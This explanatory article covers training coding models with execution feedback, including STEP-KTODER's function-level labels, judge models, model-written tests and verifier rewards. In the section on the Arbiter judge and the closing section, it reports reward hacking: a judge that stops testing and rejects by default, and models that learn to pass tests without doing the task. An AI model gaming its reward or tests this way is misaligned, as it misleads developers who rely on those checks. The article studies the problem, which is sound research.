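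By 2026 the approach was standard for coding models. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, writes that tasks built from real software changes have become a major source of training data, and that test results are "widely regarded as the most reliable reward" for these tasks.

Tests can also show which part of a program is at fault, if researchers run them on each part separately.

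### How STEP-KTODER labels each function

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, label every function in a program as well as the program itself. Their method, STEP-KTODER, uses exercises from APPS and a similar collection called TACO. It creates the labels in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the reference solution as several functions. The researchers keep the new version only if it still passes the exercise's own tests.
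2. The same model proposes four to six inputs for each function, and running the reference function supplies the expected outputs. The researchers keep tests that the reference passes and that check something about the function's output.
3. They remove the code inside the functions, leaving the names, inputs and descriptions. The model they want to train then fills in the functions, eight times per exercise.
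4. The environment runs each finished program on the exercise's tests to label the whole program. It then inserts the model's functions into the reference program, one at a time, and runs each function's own tests.

Inserting one function at a time prevents a correct function from failing because another function is faulty. The researchers also tested the functions inside the model's own programs, and 89.4% of the labels were the same.

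Labelling needs no raters, and preparing the data for one model took about 78 hours of GPU processing. But the method cannot use every exercise. The rewritten solution passed the original tests for 89% of the eligible APPS exercises but only 44% of the TACO ones. The researchers had already excluded the hardest problems because their solutions are difficult to divide into functions. About 17% of the testable functions had no valid test and so received no label.

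### The training objective

Suppose the model writes this program, a made-up example, to find the median in a list of marks separated by commas:

```python
def split_marks(text):
    return text.split(",")

def to_numbers(items):
    return [int(item) for item in items if item.strip()]

def put_in_order(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)

def median_mark(text):
    ordered = put_in_order(to_numbers(split_marks(text)))
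    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The first three functions pass their tests. The last has the fault described in the first section and returns 3 instead of 2.5 for "1,2,3,4", so the whole program fails too.

STEP-KTODER builds on a training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "correct" or "incorrect" label for each output, not a pair to compare. If KTO has only the program's label, it makes the model less likely to write any of the four functions. STEP-KTODER adds a term for each function. With the paper's default settings, training tries to minimise

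loss = (1 − v) + (1/n) · Σ (1 − vᵢ),

where n is the number of functions, v is a score for the whole program and vᵢ is a score for function i. The sum covers the functions that have labels. Each score lies between 0 and 1. For correct code, it rises as the model becomes more likely to write that code than it was before training. For incorrect code, it rises as the model becomes less likely to write it.

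At the start of training, all the scores are 0.5 and respond equally to a small change. If the program's label pushes every function down with a strength of 1, each function's own label adds a push of 0.25, upward for the three correct functions and downward for the faulty one. The correct functions get a total downward push of 0.75, and the faulty one gets 1.25. At this point the model still becomes less likely to write the correct functions, only more slowly, although Nechnech and colleagues describe them as preserved. Programs that pass their tests push correct functions up.

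### What the function labels added

The table shows how a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder did on the two hardest benchmarks after training with different labels.

| Labels used in training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Program labels only | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| Function labels only | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Program and function labels | 12.8% | 12.7% |
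| Program labels, and function labels from a judge model | 9.5% | 11.2% |

The paper reports relative gains over program labels of 11.3% and 9.5%, which are 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points in absolute terms. On BigCodeBench Hard, the model solved 19 of 148 problems instead of 17. The researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds, and function labels helped every time on both benchmarks, by 1.5 and 1.4 points on average. Two other coding models gained between 0.4 and 0.7 points. On easier benchmarks, function labels made little difference.

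These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment doesn't show whether a leading model would benefit. But it is good evidence that the labels identify the faulty code. The researchers took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions. Replacing the failing functions with the reference versions repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

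Sometimes a program passes its tests even though one of its functions fails its own. In one exercise, the program had to calculate how many time slots a list of tasks needs if identical tasks must be some distance apart. One of the model's functions accounted for the spacing but not for the slot that every task needs. For the tasks A, A, B, C and D, with at least one slot between the two As, it would return three slots instead of five. The function's own tests caught this error, which the exercise's tests missed.

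The training data for the three-billion-parameter model contained 1,397 such conflicts. Ignoring the conflicting labels lowered the score on BigCodeBench Hard to 11.5%, the same as with program labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from cases where the function labels add information that the program's label lacks.

However, a function that fails its tests in a passing program does not always have a real bug. The generated tests include unusual inputs, such as empty lists, and treat the reference function's output as correct. If the rest of the program never passes an empty list to that function, a different result for that input does not affect the program's behavior.

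The opposite conflict also occurred, in an exercise about matching pairs of shoes. The program was wrong, but both labelled functions passed because the only remaining test for the main function used an empty input. Without the program's label, training would have rewarded the main function. This may help explain why function labels alone did worse than function and program labels together.

### A judge model in place of execution

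Nechnech and colleagues also tested whether a judge model could supply the function labels. They gave GPT-5.4 mini each function's code and tests and asked it to predict whether the function would pass. Its predictions matched the actual results for 73.2% of 88,469 functions. They were correct for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones.

The overall figure is the average of the other two because the sample had about equal numbers of passing and failing functions. In the training data for the three-billion-parameter model, passing functions outnumbered failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. If the judge made errors at the same rates on this data, its overall agreement would be about 64%, and more than half of the functions it labelled "incorrect" would be ones that had passed their tests.

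These agreement figures treat execution as the truth, so, like the error rates of Wen and colleagues' raters, they are only as accurate as the tests. The training results are more independent evidence, because the two benchmarks have their own tests, which were not used for labelling. Training with the judge's labels produced a model that did worse on both benchmarks than training with program labels alone, and worse on BigCodeBench Hard than before training. This check still relies on running tests, and the paper reports only one result for training on the judge's labels.

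GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model, and newer results are better. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 900 C++ programs written for the 2026 contests of USACO, a US programming competition. Two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 67% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the code, was right 94.8% of the time on the easier problems and 82.4% on the harder ones.

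They also trained a smaller model, Arbiter, which can write and run its own tests before giving a verdict. When they rewarded it only for the right verdict, it largely stopped testing, and its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could usually get the verdict right by rejecting the program without testing. Its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

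The final version earns 0.05 points out of 1 for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 if it supplies a valid input on which the program fails. Its accuracy on the USACO programs rose from 71.4% to 87.4% with training.

### Tests written by models

STEP-KTODER can use a reference solution to work out expected outputs. For a new request, a model that writes tests has to find both an input that reveals an error and the correct output for that input. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models managed each.

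One example is a function that should return the next palindrome, a number that reads the same backwards. A faulty version gives the right result only for multiples of 10. A test that expects 121 for the input 120 is correct but does not expose the fault, while a test that expects 131 for the input 123 does.

When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 7B for ordinary tests, 26% of the inputs exposed a fault in the program and 57% of the expected outputs were correct. When they showed it the faulty program and asked for a test that would break it, 40% of the inputs exposed the fault but only 41% of the expected outputs were correct. The share of tests with both a fault-exposing input and a correct expected output barely changed, from 13.5% to 14.7%. Their training method, UTGen, raised it to 20.2%.

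The trade-off did not appear in every model. GPT-4o's expected outputs became slightly more accurate when it tried to break the program, and both parts were correct in a third of its tests. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but a new model still has to get both parts right.

Imperfect tests can still be useful when their results are combined. Prasad and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write ten programs for each HumanEval+ problem, then generated three tests per program and chose the program that passed the most tests. Programs chosen with UTGen's tests were correct 88.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% for those chosen by a reward model that scored programs without running them and 81.6% for a single program taken without selection.

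Votes do not help if the tests share the program's mistake. A model that reads the faulty median function from the first section before writing a test might produce this assertion:

```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

A test can run without an error and still accept a faulty function and reject a correct one. In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that feedback from running tests helps models make those tests executable. Ensuring that the expected results are right remains an open problem.

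Nechnech and colleagues checked their generated tests by changing the reference functions, for example by reversing a comparison or altering a number. The tests rejected 92.6% of the 27,958 changed functions. They could miss a larger share of a model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect than these changes.

*CodeMidas* (2026) uses model-written tests as the reward for training coding agents. After the agents have attempted the tasks, the method reviews their solutions to find wrong test verdicts and drops tasks that every attempt solved or every attempt failed. A task that no attempt solves may have unfair tests, like some of those in SWE-bench Verified.

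### Judging code that cannot easily run

Some code has no usable execution environment. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, point out that setting one up can take a lot of work or be impossible for a wide range of industrial projects. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) notes that thorough test suites for real projects are hard to obtain. A code completion may also be a fragment that cannot run by itself.

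Yadavally and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus read a patch and predict the result of each test without running it. It was right for 84.8% of the tests, but about 85% of them passed, so predicting "pass" every time would have done as well. When predicting whether a patch would pass every test, it was right 71.4% of the time. Another method in the comparison predicted success for every patch and was right 31.3% of the time, so predicting failure for every patch would have scored about 69%. Yadavally and colleagues' method doesn't require building an environment, but someone still has to write the reference tests.

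Reading the code is more useful as an addition to execution. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read the full record of a coding agent's attempt and score it between 0 and 1. In the agent's training, an attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus this score, and a finished attempt that failed earned only the score. A passing attempt therefore never earned less than a failing one, but the agent could also learn from differences in score between failed attempts.

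An agent trained with both tests and a reward model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. Training with the reward model alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result. An agent trained with another reward model, whose scores were a poor guide to the chance that an attempt was correct, solved 12.0% of SWE-bench Live, compared with 20.0% after training on tests alone. The two reward models were about equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, so that common check would not have revealed the problem.

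The reward model also depended on execution, because Shum and colleagues used test results to label its training data. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model instead of a separate reward model. The model compares only attempts that had the same test result, so its comparisons can never rank a failing attempt above a passing one.

### What people still supply

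A model trained on tests can learn to pass them without doing the task. The Qwen Team argue that the gap between passing the tests and doing the task widens as training continues, and they conclude that developers have to keep improving the checks as the models improve.

One alternative is to prove that a program is correct for every input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models with a reward based on how much of such a proof a program verifier accepts. On one benchmark, training raised the share of programs that passed the verifier from 66.1% to 93.5%. But the verifier needs a precise specification of what the program should do, and if the specification describes the wrong behaviour, the program can pass and still be wrong.

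The task description needs checking as well. The Qwen Team found instructions that referred to private discussions, and tests that required a typo from the original code. They built an agent to find such tasks and compared its judgements with human labels. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the agent scored up to 95 out of 100 for judging whether the instructions were clear, but no more than 81 for judging whether the tests matched them. Filtering the tasks with this agent improved training results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the other.

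STEP-KTODER also depends on people's earlier work, since its exercises came with descriptions, solutions and tests. For the USACO programs, Deng and colleagues hired experienced programmers to write software that checks whether a test input follows each problem's rules. Without this software, an invalid input could count as proof of a bug. They also wrote special checks for six problems with more than one right answer.

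Three competitive programmers then reviewed 400 of Arbiter's explanations of its verdicts. Arbiter had found a working counterexample for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. In the latter cases, the program did fail, but a person had to read the explanation to see that it did not give the right reason.
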